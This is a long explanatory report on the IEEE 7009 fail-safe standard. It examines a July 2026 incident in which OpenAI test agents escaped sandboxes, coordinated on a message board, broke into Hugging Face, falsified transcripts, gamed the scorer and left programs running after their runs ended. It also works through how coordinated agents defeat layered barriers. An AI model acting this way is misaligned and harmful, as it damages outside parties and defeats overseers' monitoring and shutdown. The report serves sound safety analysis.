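IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for designing autonomous systems that do little harm when they fail. A fail-safe mechanism limits that harm, for instance by moving the system to a known safe state. Trains have had fail-safe brakes since the nineteenth century. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe bursts. Autonomous systems are harder to protect because they can make dangerous mistakes when nothing has broken. For example, a delivery robot in perfect working order can drive into a canal if its map is wrong.

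IEEE 7009-2024 is the standard in the P7000 series most closely related to the AGI committee's request that systems fail gracefully, but it came out of reliability engineering rather than AGI research.

### Seven years of drafting

IEEE authorised the project on 15 June 2017, six weeks after John Havens, the Global Initiative's executive director, filed the request. According to the authorisation form, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), Danit Gal was the working group's first chair. The IEEE Reliability Society sponsored the project jointly with a Computer Society committee on software and systems engineering. The plan was for about thirty people to take part, with a first ballot in December 2018 and a finished draft in October 2019.

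IEEE publicised the project that November in an announcement carried by Intellectual Property Watch (2017). In it, Satoshi Tadokoro, president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, regretted that public discussion of robots sometimes included "incorrect information from fiction and imagination", and promised knowledge based on accepted facts. Malfunctions suited this approach because engineers have many real cases to study.

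Ken Wallace's short guide to the literature behind the standard, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, dates the ballot to between November 2023 and March 2024, so it started nearly five years behind schedule. IEEE approved the standard on 20 May 2024 and published it on 5 July, with Wallace as chair of the working group (IEEE, 2024). The original authorisation ran only to the end of 2021, so IEEE must have given the group more time.

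Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, described the work partway through. They presented the paper in October 2021, while the group was still discussing some issues. Gal and Wallace were among the eight authors. The paper attributes failures to stress from the operating environment, worn components, and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. An inspection for worn parts would not reveal a bad model, because the system may work exactly as designed until it meets something its designers did not expect.

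The two examples, aircraft and robot lawnmowers, come from a heavily regulated sector and a lightly regulated one, and a single standard has trouble serving both. An aircraft manufacturer already has to satisfy a regulator and needs requirements that fit the existing rules. A company that makes robot lawnmowers may have few such rules to follow and no staff who have ever written a safety analysis. Requirements strict enough for the aircraft could be far too expensive for the lawnmower, while requirements that suit the lawnmower would add nothing to aviation.

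The record of *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) lists contributors from institutions including Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, universities in Ireland, Britain and South Africa, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre on AI and society. Marie Farrell, who was the working group's secretary, specialises in formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether software meets its specification. Farrell has applied them to space robots and an aircraft engine controller.

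### The missing scale from weak to strong

In 2017 IEEE promised that the standard would provide a way to test how safely a system fails, grade it "on a scale from weak to strong" and certify the result. It would also explain how to improve a system that did badly. The scope IEEE (2024) published with the finished standard contains neither promise. It keeps only the general aim of a "practical, technical baseline" of methods and tools that developers, users and regulators can use to design fail-safe mechanisms.

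The catalogue of StandICT.eu, a European project on technology standards, lists the standard as published but still shows the 2017 scope. A buyer relying on the catalogue could ask a manufacturer for a grade that IEEE no longer promises. The standard's 45 pages may still contain levels or test procedures, despite the shorter scope. IEEE offers the document free through its GET programme, so a buyer can check before writing the standard into a contract.

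Wallace calls the standard a "requirement-based framework", which suggests that a design either meets a requirement or does not. By contrast, IEC 61508, a family of international standards on the safety of electronic systems, uses a scale of four "safety integrity levels". Each level applies to a single safety function, such as an emergency brake, rather than to the whole machine. At level 1, a function that is rarely needed may fail between one time in 100 and one time in ten. At level 4, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times.

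A scale for whole systems is much harder to design because the ranking can depend on where people use them. Suppose robot A detects 99% of steering faults and then needs 1.5 metres to stop, while robot B detects 90% and needs 0.3 metres. On a pavement where a fault leaves the robot one metre from the road, A never stops in time, but B does in 900 of 1,000 faults. In a square with five metres to spare, the ranking reverses, because A stops safely in 990 of 1,000 faults and B in 900. Winfield's group had a similar problem with transparency and gave IEEE 7001 a separate scale for each audience. A fail-safe standard might need a separate scale for each setting, and there are far more settings than audiences.

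### The evidence base

The working group's literature list became public on 10 August 2024 as the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024). Wallace had used methods from evidence-based medicine to compile the larger collection behind it, which was meant to help companies make engineering decisions. Doctors who use these methods look for all the good research on a treatment and give more weight to careful reviews than to a single striking result.

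Reviewers checked each work before it entered the larger collection. Wallace's group then searched the collection for forty terms, including "harm", "monitor", "recover" and parts of words such as "anomal". A work had to match only one term. Since the terms also included "event" and "self", the search must have returned a lot of irrelevant material. The results went through a second review to determine which to keep, and the group could also add works that the search had missed.

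The group formalised the list in December 2022, with 263 sources, to help members review drafts before the ballot. Version 2.1 has 505, about a fifth of the collection:

| Kind of source | Number |
|---|---|
| Surveys and systematic reviews | 365 |
| Single empirical studies | 70 |
| Standards and other reference works | 44 |
| Summaries | 20 |
| Operational information | 6 |

Most of the list therefore consists of surveys and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. They are a sensible way to cover a large field, but they take time to write and can miss the newest technology. The list, Wallace's *7009X EB*, contains several duplicates, so the real number of works is slightly lower than 505. For example, one review of adaptive software appears under both 2017 and 2018.

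The sources cover aircraft, nuclear power stations, cars, trains, ships, mines, chemical plants, hospitals and robots. They include official reports on famous accidents, such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. They also include a satirical 2003 medical paper that looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. The paper is relevant to safety engineers because they cannot crash large numbers of airliners to see which design works best.

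The list also includes many entries on machine learning, including surveys of reinforcement learning, attacks on neural networks, and ways of testing them. A 2023 entry examines whether language models can help analyse aviation incident reports, so it treats the models as tools for studying other systems' failures. None of the titles mentions AGI, corrigibility or AI alignment.

Wallace warns readers not to assume that a listed work influenced the standard. For example, the list includes IEEE 7009-2024 itself, which could not have been evidence for its own drafting. It also includes papers by Farrell and other members of the group. Like the AGI committee's references, the list partly reflects the group's membership, but this is much less of a problem with 505 entries from so many industries.

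### Failures, hazards and safe states

IEEE (2024) indexes the standard in its online library under terms such as "hazardous situations", "behavioral anomalies", "residual risk" and "responsible stakeholder". These keywords show the standard's subject but not its requirements. They are common terms in safety engineering, and the works in the evidence base explain how engineers use them.

*Basic concepts and taxonomy of dependable and secure computing*, a 2004 paper on the list, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a mistake in a program, may cause an error, which is an incorrect internal state. A failure happens when the system stops providing correct service. The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket involved all three. Its guidance software had no protection against one number becoming too large (the fault). During launch, the number no longer fitted in the space reserved for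 it (the error). The guidance units then stopped providing valid data, and the rocket swerved and broke up (the failure).

This vocabulary works less well for a system that learned its task from examples. An investigator can identify a failure only by comparing what the system did with what it should have done, and for many learned tasks nobody has written that down in full.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exposes someone or something to it. A robot with a heavy arm is a hazard even in an empty room, but the situation becomes hazardous when a child walks in. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Residual risk is what remains after engineers add protections, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable. In the 2017 authorisation form, IEEE counted harm to society and the environment as well as to users, which is broad enough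 to include very large accidents.

The simplest way to detect a problem is to set a limit, such as a maximum motor temperature. A system can also compare two sensors, or compare its behaviour with a model of what is normal. Several of the listed surveys cover runtime verification, in which a separate program checks every step a system takes against a formal rule, such as that a robot never moves its arm while a person is within reach. The program can stop the arm whatever caused the main software's mistake, but it needs a working sensor to detect the person.

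The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen without a good comparison of sensor readings. Both investigation reports are on the list. The aircraft had software that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, but it relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the airflow. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, even though the other sensor's readings were correct.

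Choosing the safe state can be just as difficult. IEEE's 2017 form referred to criteria to "terminate unsuccessful or compromised operations", and stopping is the right choice for many machines, but it was disastrous for the Ariane 5. The rocket had two guidance units in case one broke, and each was designed to shut down if it detected an internal error. This made sense for a random hardware fault, since the other unit could take over. But both units ran the same software, so they shut down for the same reason within a fraction of a second of each other. Continuing with an estimated value would have been much safer.

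Engineers therefore distinguish several responses to a fault. A 2021 paper on the list uses the terms fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe for cars. A fail-operational system keeps working as specified, perhaps by switching to a backup. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, as when a car limits its speed. A fail-safe system, in the narrow sense, stops its normal task and moves to a safe state. One machine may need all three responses for different faults.

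The system must also reach the safe state before anyone gets hurt. If *t*₁ is the time it takes to detect the fault, *t*₂ the time it takes to reach safety, and *T* the time from the fault to the earliest possible harm, the design has to satisfy:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ < *T*

Handing control to a person often makes *t*₂ much longer, because the person has to work out what is happening. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the probes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilots misunderstood the situation and stalled an aircraft that could still fly. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The French report on the accident is also in the evidence base. A design that relies on human control as its safe state should at least come with evidence that the human can take over in time.

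Finally, the developer has to document all this. Many of the listed sources concern assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence such as test results. This gives a regulator specific claims and evidence to challenge, but it can also become a paperwork exercise. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the loss of a British military aircraft and its fourteen crew, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the type, which had flown successfully for some thirty years, was safe. They missed the danger that destroyed this aircraft.

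### Example: a delivery robot loses its position

Suppose a company runs small robots that deliver groceries along pavements. Each robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and keeps one metre from the kerb. It works out its position from satellite signals. Between tall buildings, the signals may disappear, or they may bounce off walls and cause the robot to calculate a position that looks normal but is wrong. The figures in this example are invented.

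The hazard is that the robot drifts off the pavement into traffic, where a cyclist could hit it or a driver could swerve to avoid it. The engineers also consider harm that the remedy could cause. For example, a robot that stops in a narrow passage can force someone in a wheelchair into the road.

**Detection.** Missing signals are easy to detect. To catch false ones, the robot compares the satellite position with an estimate it makes by counting wheel turns and measuring changes of direction. If the two disagree by more than a set amount for half a second, it stops using the satellite position. If the engineers set that amount too low, the robots will stop every few streets and the company will be tempted to switch the alarm off. If they set it too high, a robot may be in the road before it detects the error.

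**Fallback.** The robot now relies on its wheels, and its estimate gets worse as it moves. The company's measurements show that it may be up to 0.3 metres off by the time it detects the fault, and that the error can grow by 2 centimetres for every metre travelled. The engineers set a limit of 0.6 metres, which leaves 0.4 metres before the kerb. The greatest distance *d* that the robot may travel is given by:

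0.3 + 0.02*d* = 0.6, so *d* = 15 metres

The robot would cover this distance in ten seconds at its usual speed. Instead it slows to 0.5 metres per second, which takes one metre. After allowing for the final stop, it has almost 14 metres, or about 28 seconds, to find a good place to wait.

To enter its safe state, the robot stops beside a wall, away from doors and crossings, puts on its brakes and lights, and alerts a human operator. It may not move again until the satellite position and its own estimate agree, or the operator collects it. But if it loses its position halfway across a road, stopping there would be more dangerous than continuing. A ten-metre crossing is within the 15-metre limit, so the robot finishes crossing at normal speed, still watching for traffic, and stops on the other side.

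Engineers test the robot by deliberately blocking or falsifying the satellite signal, a method called fault injection. Suppose they do this 300 times under varied conditions and the robot always detects the fault. If the true chance of missing it were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they can be about 95% confident that the robot misses fewer than one fault in a hundred. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 successful tests. The result applies only to conditions like those tested, so 300 runs on dry days would provide little evidence about snow, when the wheels slip.

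**Residual risk.** The company's robots make 10,000 trips a day and lose their position on one trip in a thousand, or ten times a day. If they miss 1% of these faults, one robot will go astray every ten days. If one in a hundred stray robots ends up in traffic, that will happen about once every three years. Somebody with the authority to delay the launch has to decide whether this risk is acceptable. An extra camera might make such incidents much rarer, and if the company rejects it because of its cost, it should record that reason.

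**Record.** Before launch, the engineers write down the hazard, their assumptions (such as the 2 centimetres per metre), the test results, and who accepted the remaining risk. After each incident, the robot stores its last trusted position, the readings that disagreed, its commands, and where it stopped. The operator adds what happened next. If the company finds from these records that the error grows by 4 centimetres per metre on wet cobbles, the safe distance there is only 7.5 metres, and the company has to change the design.

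A drone with the same fault would need a different plan. It can't stop by switching off its motors. Without knowing its position, it can't fly home, and the wind may carry it away if it tries to hover. Its best option may be to descend slowly and use a downward camera to avoid people. So even for one simple fault, a general standard can require a company to identify a safe state and test how the machine reaches it, but it can't specify the safe state for every machine.

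### The extension on anomalous behaviour

IEEE authorised an extension, P7009.1, on 12 November 2024, again with Wallace as chair. The group had already started by then, since the evidence base included literature for the extension by July. According to IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the project covers capabilities for intervening when a system behaves anomalously during operation. The aim is to preserve "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", which is close to the usual engineering definition of safety.

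P7009.1 extends IEEE 7009 from the design of systems to their use. Its interventions would be part of a safety management system, an organisation's procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, reporting incidents and checking that repairs work. Airlines and hospitals already have such procedures. The literature search for the extension included terms from both fields, such as "near miss", an event that almost caused harm, and "never event", a medical mistake so serious and preventable that it should never happen.

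An anomaly does not have to be a failure. Suppose the delivery robots start taking twice as long at one crossing. Every robot is following its rules and none has reported a fault, but the delay may mean that new roadworks are confusing their cameras. An operator who notices can reroute the robots before one makes a mistake. If operators don't look for such changes, they may get used to the delay, and then to longer ones, which safety researchers call the normalisation of deviance. The evidence base includes a review of this phenomenon.

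The scope leaves the working group to decide whether a person, a separate program or the system itself should intervene, and how unusual the behaviour must be before that happens. An automatic intervention can be much faster than a human one, but it can also be wrong, as the 737 MAX software was. The group may also have to deal with a system that keeps going after someone intervenes. A delivery robot's brakes can still stop it in that case, provided the designers have kept them separate from its route-planning software.

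In January 2026, IEEE still listed P7009.1 as an active project. In June, its page for the published standard listed no active projects for the same working group. IEEE may have closed the project, or the page may have been incomplete. Under IEEE's usual four-year limit, the group would have until about the end of 2028 to finish.

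## Whether fail-safe design works for general-purpose AI agents

The engineers in the delivery robot example could plan for failure because they could rely on four assumptions:

- They could list the main hazards in advance.
- The robot could detect that something had gone wrong.
- It had a safe state and enough time to reach it.
- It did not work against its own brakes.

It is much less clear that these assumptions hold for an AI agent built on a general-purpose language model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published detailed reports the next month, so each assumption can be checked against a real case.

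### The July 2026 incident

According to its technical report, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, drove most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

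The agents found they could leave each other messages on a shared service meant for installing software, and later reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production servers, partly with credentials that other people had exposed online. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking more for information about how OpenAI scored the test than for the answers.

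OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after the shared service crashed; responders found that agents had gained administrator access | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
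| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Investigated, then stopped ExploitGym |
| 20 July | Evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut network access |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Listing the hazards

OpenAI designed its controls to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had anticipated the general hazard. But it did not expect agents with separate tasks to start working together, or to attack another company for clues about a test. Engineers can probably list the broad kinds of harm an agent might cause, such as damage to other people's computers, but they have much less hope of listing the ways it might cause them. A delivery robot can end up in the road in only a few ways, while an agent that writes its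 own software can invent new ways to cause harm.

Some of the hazards were ordinary, however. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking for broken tasks is conventional engineering and might have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat.

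The incident also fits one of the causes of failure that Farrell and colleagues identified, a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. The agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But METR found that they expected the scoring program to read the records of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Because of their mistaken belief, they spent days breaking into another company.

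### Detecting failure in time

A fail-safe design has to detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, agents first reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers came about 76 hours later. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, more than a week after that leak, so the design did not meet this condition.

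The alarms worked fairly well, but people did not understand them or did not pass the information on. An alert about hacking is also hard to interpret during a test of hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

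OpenAI now uses AI to check many agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It claims that if this monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The alert may still have come too late to protect a customer of the cloud service Modal. On 9 July, about 32 hours after reaching the internet, agents broke into a program the customer was running there, although Modal's own platform was not affected.

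Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined to make it look as if they had run different commands. The cases it noticed were small tests of this method. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its monitors and graders see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless METR's transcripts differed from those logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. The agents discussed their tampering openly in their written reasoning, which helped the investigators. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and an agent trying to fool human investigators might be more careful.

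### Stopping an agent, and what it leaves behind

An agent under test has a simpler safe state than a drone. Nobody depends on its work, so the operator can end the run, revoke its credentials and cut its network connection. There is some evidence that ending runs worked in July. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack slowed considerably. METR does not know why they stopped, and thinks the attack may also have slowed because the agents were finding little of use. OpenAI describes no resistance from the agents in its account of the later shutdown.

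But OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work that it knew of involving the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that it had no single way to do this in July.

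Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. The agents had already downloaded private code from Hugging Face. Some had set up automatic programs to send information back to the message board after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. An operator therefore has to find and remove what an agent leaves behind before the system is safe again.

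The safe state is less obvious for a general-purpose agent. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database. If the operator stops it halfway, doctors may find some records in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. It may be safer to let the agent finish the current batch, much as the delivery robot finishes crossing the road. But the operator must then trust the agent for a few more minutes, which is a bad idea if the agent is misbehaving.

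### When the system works against its safeguards

Several layers of protection can make an accidental failure extremely unlikely, but the odds change when AI agents search for gaps in those layers and share what they find. Train brakes do not face this problem, because a train does not look for ways to keep its brakes off.

If an agent must get past three barriers and has an independent 1% chance of passing each, its chance of passing all three in one attempt is 0.01³, or one in a million. If 1,200 such agents make one attempt each, the chance that at least one gets out is about 0.1%.

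Now suppose the agents can save their progress, so that when one agent passes a barrier, all the others can start from the next. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 passes a given barrier is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99999

The agents will almost certainly get through all three barriers. The defender can restore much of the original protection by detecting the first breach, closing it and making the agents start again. Layered protection therefore depends heavily on detection and cleanup, which were both weak in July.

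METR reports that agents posted working credentials and attack methods for others to use, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help the other agents. At least one agent, quoted in the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but a few such refusals offer little protection when hundreds of other agents continue.

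OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and they exploited them more often as training went on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. This conclusion supports the AGI committee's view that restrictions should be a backup for a system that is already safe by design.

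### The case for layered defences

A safety engineer could reasonably object that the July incident shows what happens without good fail-safe design. The agents shared credentials and a service that many of them could write to, and staff restarted the tests two days after finding a serious break-in. Engineers in older industries would recognise all of these as mistakes.

OpenAI's new measures are recognisably fail-safe engineering. The company is putting risky agents in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions, and adding tripwires. When the responsible teams receive an alert, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after an alert. OpenAI is also working on a system that, on the same principle as a train's air brakes, would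 end a test automatically if nobody responds.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A pause is expensive, but it gives a training programme a safe state.

The safeguards in OpenAI's products appear to help as well. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. Even seven could matter, because one agent's discovery can be enough for the rest. A separate AI reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

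This is a good argument for better engineering, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. A commenter on the LessWrong version wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and had documented 44 cases of agent misconduct at major developers.

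Fail-safe design works best for the things around an agent, such as its credentials, its network connection and the computer it runs on. Engineers can test these and set them to fail closed. They can't use the same methods to show that the agent won't look for gaps in these safeguards, and any gap they miss matters more if the agent is looking for one.

### The European code of practice

The published scope of IEEE 7009 does not mention loss of control, but the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. Companies that sign the code must always assess four "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, major cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing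 the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is very close to the AGI committee's concern with corrigibility.

Signatories agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must allow a safety margin for the possibility that something bypasses or disables their safeguards. The code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so signatories cannot assume that a model won't tamper with its safeguards.

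They also have to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. An initial report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes a week to discover what its agents did can report a week later than one that finds out immediately.

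A near miss is grounds for reviewing a company's safety framework if it suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The break-in OpenAI found on 5 July, before any known attack on Hugging Face's servers, looks like such a near miss.

The code has two important limits. Companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify them to the AI Office. They also have to give the office a full report on a model only before putting it on the market, which may never happen with a research model. Other commitments do cover development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this gap by covering some internal uses of the company's models where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

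Signing the code is voluntary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting describe the code as a tool for complying with the AI Act. The act's duties bind providers of the most advanced models on the European market whether or not they sign, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has met those duties.

### Safety cases

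A developer can also write a safety case, or assurance case, for an AI system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about doing this for the most advanced AI as still young. The European code similarly requires a company to explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being valid.

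The second requirement would have been useful in July. A safety case for ExploitGym might have claimed that the test could not harm outsiders because the agents could not reach the internet, monitoring would detect it if they did, and staff would then stop them in time. By 6 July, people at OpenAI had evidence against all three claims. Agents had reached the internet in May, they had kept administrator access for more than a week, and staff had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. Anyone responsible for keeping the safety case up to date would have had to fix it before the tests resumed on 7 July.

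A safety case can also create false confidence, as the loss of the Nimrod aircraft showed. How much a safety case can be trusted depends mostly on whether someone has the power to reject it. A regulator who can refuse permission to operate has a strong reason to look for mistakes, while a developer that judges its own safety case may be tempted to accept a weak one.

| | IEEE 7009-2024 | European code | Safety case |
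|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Developers, users and regulators of autonomous systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer or operator of a particular system |
| What it requires | Effective fail-safe mechanisms | Assessment of four named risks, a decision on whether to proceed, and incident reports | An argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe |
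| Loss of control | Not in the published scope | Named and defined | Covered if the developer includes it |
| Force | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulator requires it | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | Depends on who can reject it |

Neither the safety and security chapter of the European code nor OpenAI's plan of action after the July incident cites IEEE 7009 or *Ethically Aligned Design*. The chapter's only visible link to IEEE is a reference to 802.1x, an IEEE standard for checking devices before they join a network, in a list of ordinary security measures. The first standard OpenAI names in its governance framework is ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI. The code allows companies to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so a company could still offer its use of IEEE 7009 as evidence for some of its safeguards.

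## IEEE's relaunched initiative and advanced AI

In 2023 the executive committee of the Global Initiative, the programme behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, agreed to relaunch the programme, which IEEE now calls the Global Initiative 2.0. IEEE gives the spread of large language models and other generative AI as the main reason, and also mentions disinformation and new rules that sometimes contradict each other. Its description of the new programme mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, although AI had become far more general since IEEE left the AGI chapter out of the First Edition, and the relaunch was an opportunity to return to it.

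### Safety first

IEEE puts public safety at the centre of the relaunched programme. It wants developers to follow a "safety-first principle", and the main work it has announced is a report called "Beyond Risk Framing in AI Governance". The report is meant to move AI governance from reducing risks to building safety into AI from the start. IEEE's explanation breaks off with the incomplete sentence "This paradigm shift challenges the risk-centric."

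IEEE calls this approach "safety by design," which sounds like the AGI committee's "safe by design" but may mean much less. A developer who plans from the start to run an AI agent in a locked-down sandbox has made safety part of the design in the ordinary sense, but not in the committee's. IEEE does not define its phrase, so it is unclear whether the sandbox would qualify.

It is also hard to govern AI without talking about risk. Suppose a hospital finds that an agent for checking prescriptions makes one serious mistake in 100,000, while its pharmacists make three. "Safety first" could justify using the agent or waiting until it makes none. Somebody has to compare the risks and decide which are acceptable, and IEEE 7009 and the European code of practice both depend on this.

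IEEE adds on the initiative's working site that safety is well understood in reliability engineering but often misunderstood in "sociotechnical systems", where technology, people and institutions affect each other. This is a fair point. In the July 2026 incident, for example, OpenAI's alarms worked better than the procedures for responding to them.

The relaunched initiative has four goals:

- **Standards.** A subgroup will explore another family of standards, for generative AI and large language models.
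- **Toolkits.** Members will write practical guidance for particular industries and for governments, based on a "do no harm" philosophy.
- **AI Safety Champions.** A community of experts will share good practice inside and outside IEEE.
- **The 7000 series.** A campaign will make the existing standards better known and show how to use them together.

The safety champions could include researchers like those who wrote the AGI chapter, but IEEE doesn't say whom it has recruited. The 2016 draft listed the members of every committee, but in October 2026 IEEE's page for the new initiative named no chair and listed no committees or publications. The report on risk framing was still something the initiative "will work on" three years after the decision to relaunch.

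IEEE discusses disinformation at greater length than any other harm, because of its effects on politics and trust. Generative AI could make disinformation much worse, and might even contribute to a catastrophe, such as a war that starts over a faked video. But the AGI committee was mainly worried about models that don't obey instructions, and a propagandist can spread disinformation using a fully obedient model.

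### The name without a new edition

There is no sign of a new edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and producing one is not among the initiative's four goals. IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* mentions that the 2016 project led to "a second edition", but this probably refers to the 2017 draft or the 2019 edition rather than a newer one.

IEEE has also reused the title. The Global Initiative started a series of papers called "Ethically Aligned Design for Business", and in the first, IEEE advises companies on hiring for AI ethics and provides a framework for judging whether they are ready. In March 2026 an approved draft went on sale titled *Recommended Practice for Ethically Aligned Design of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adaptive Instructional Systems* (IEEE, 2026), for teaching software that adjusts to each learner. Neither is a successor to the 2019 edition, so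 the 2017 draft is apparently still the last version to cover superintelligence.

### What CertifAIEd certifies

IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics, CertifAIEd, has one branch for people and one for products. The branch for people is open to professionals who have used AI in their work for at least a year, and they must take a course and pass an exam.

Product certification takes more work. According to IEEE, assessors first draw up an ethics profile, which establishes how much ethical risk the product carries and which criteria apply. They then use evidence from the company to check the product against those criteria. If the product passes, the company receives a mark it can show customers. Certification could be especially useful to a small company that cannot afford its own ethics specialists.

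The criteria fall into four groups, which ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* sets out:

- Transparency covers the values built into a system and openness about the choices its developers made.
- Accountability means that the people and organisations behind a system "remain responsible for their outcomes", even if it learns and acts by itself.
- Algorithmic bias covers repeated errors that lead to unfair results.
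- Privacy covers respect for people's private lives and public identities.

Accountability is the criterion closest to the AGI committee's concerns. Under it, a company whose agents broke into someone else's servers could not excuse itself by blaming the agents. However, a company can accept full responsibility for a system and still be unable to stop it.

IEEE (2022) assesses accountability with a method based on "drivers and inhibitors", the things that help or hinder an ethical quality. For example, a driver might be a rule that a named manager must approve every release, and an inhibitor might be a bonus for releasing early. An assessor could use the same method to examine whether operators can shut a system down, and IEEE allows companies to adapt the criteria to particular uses. Without that adaptation, none of the four groups is about preventing physical harm or loss of control.

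IEEE has extended the programme's ideas to generative AI, with an emphasis on fairness. Its *Mitigating AI Risk* recommends measures such as disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get a favourable result. If an AI recruiter recommends 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 indicates no bias. This is a useful check on a recruiter, but it measures only fairness, so a chatbot that gave bomb-making instructions to 5% of the women and 5% of the men who asked would also score 1.

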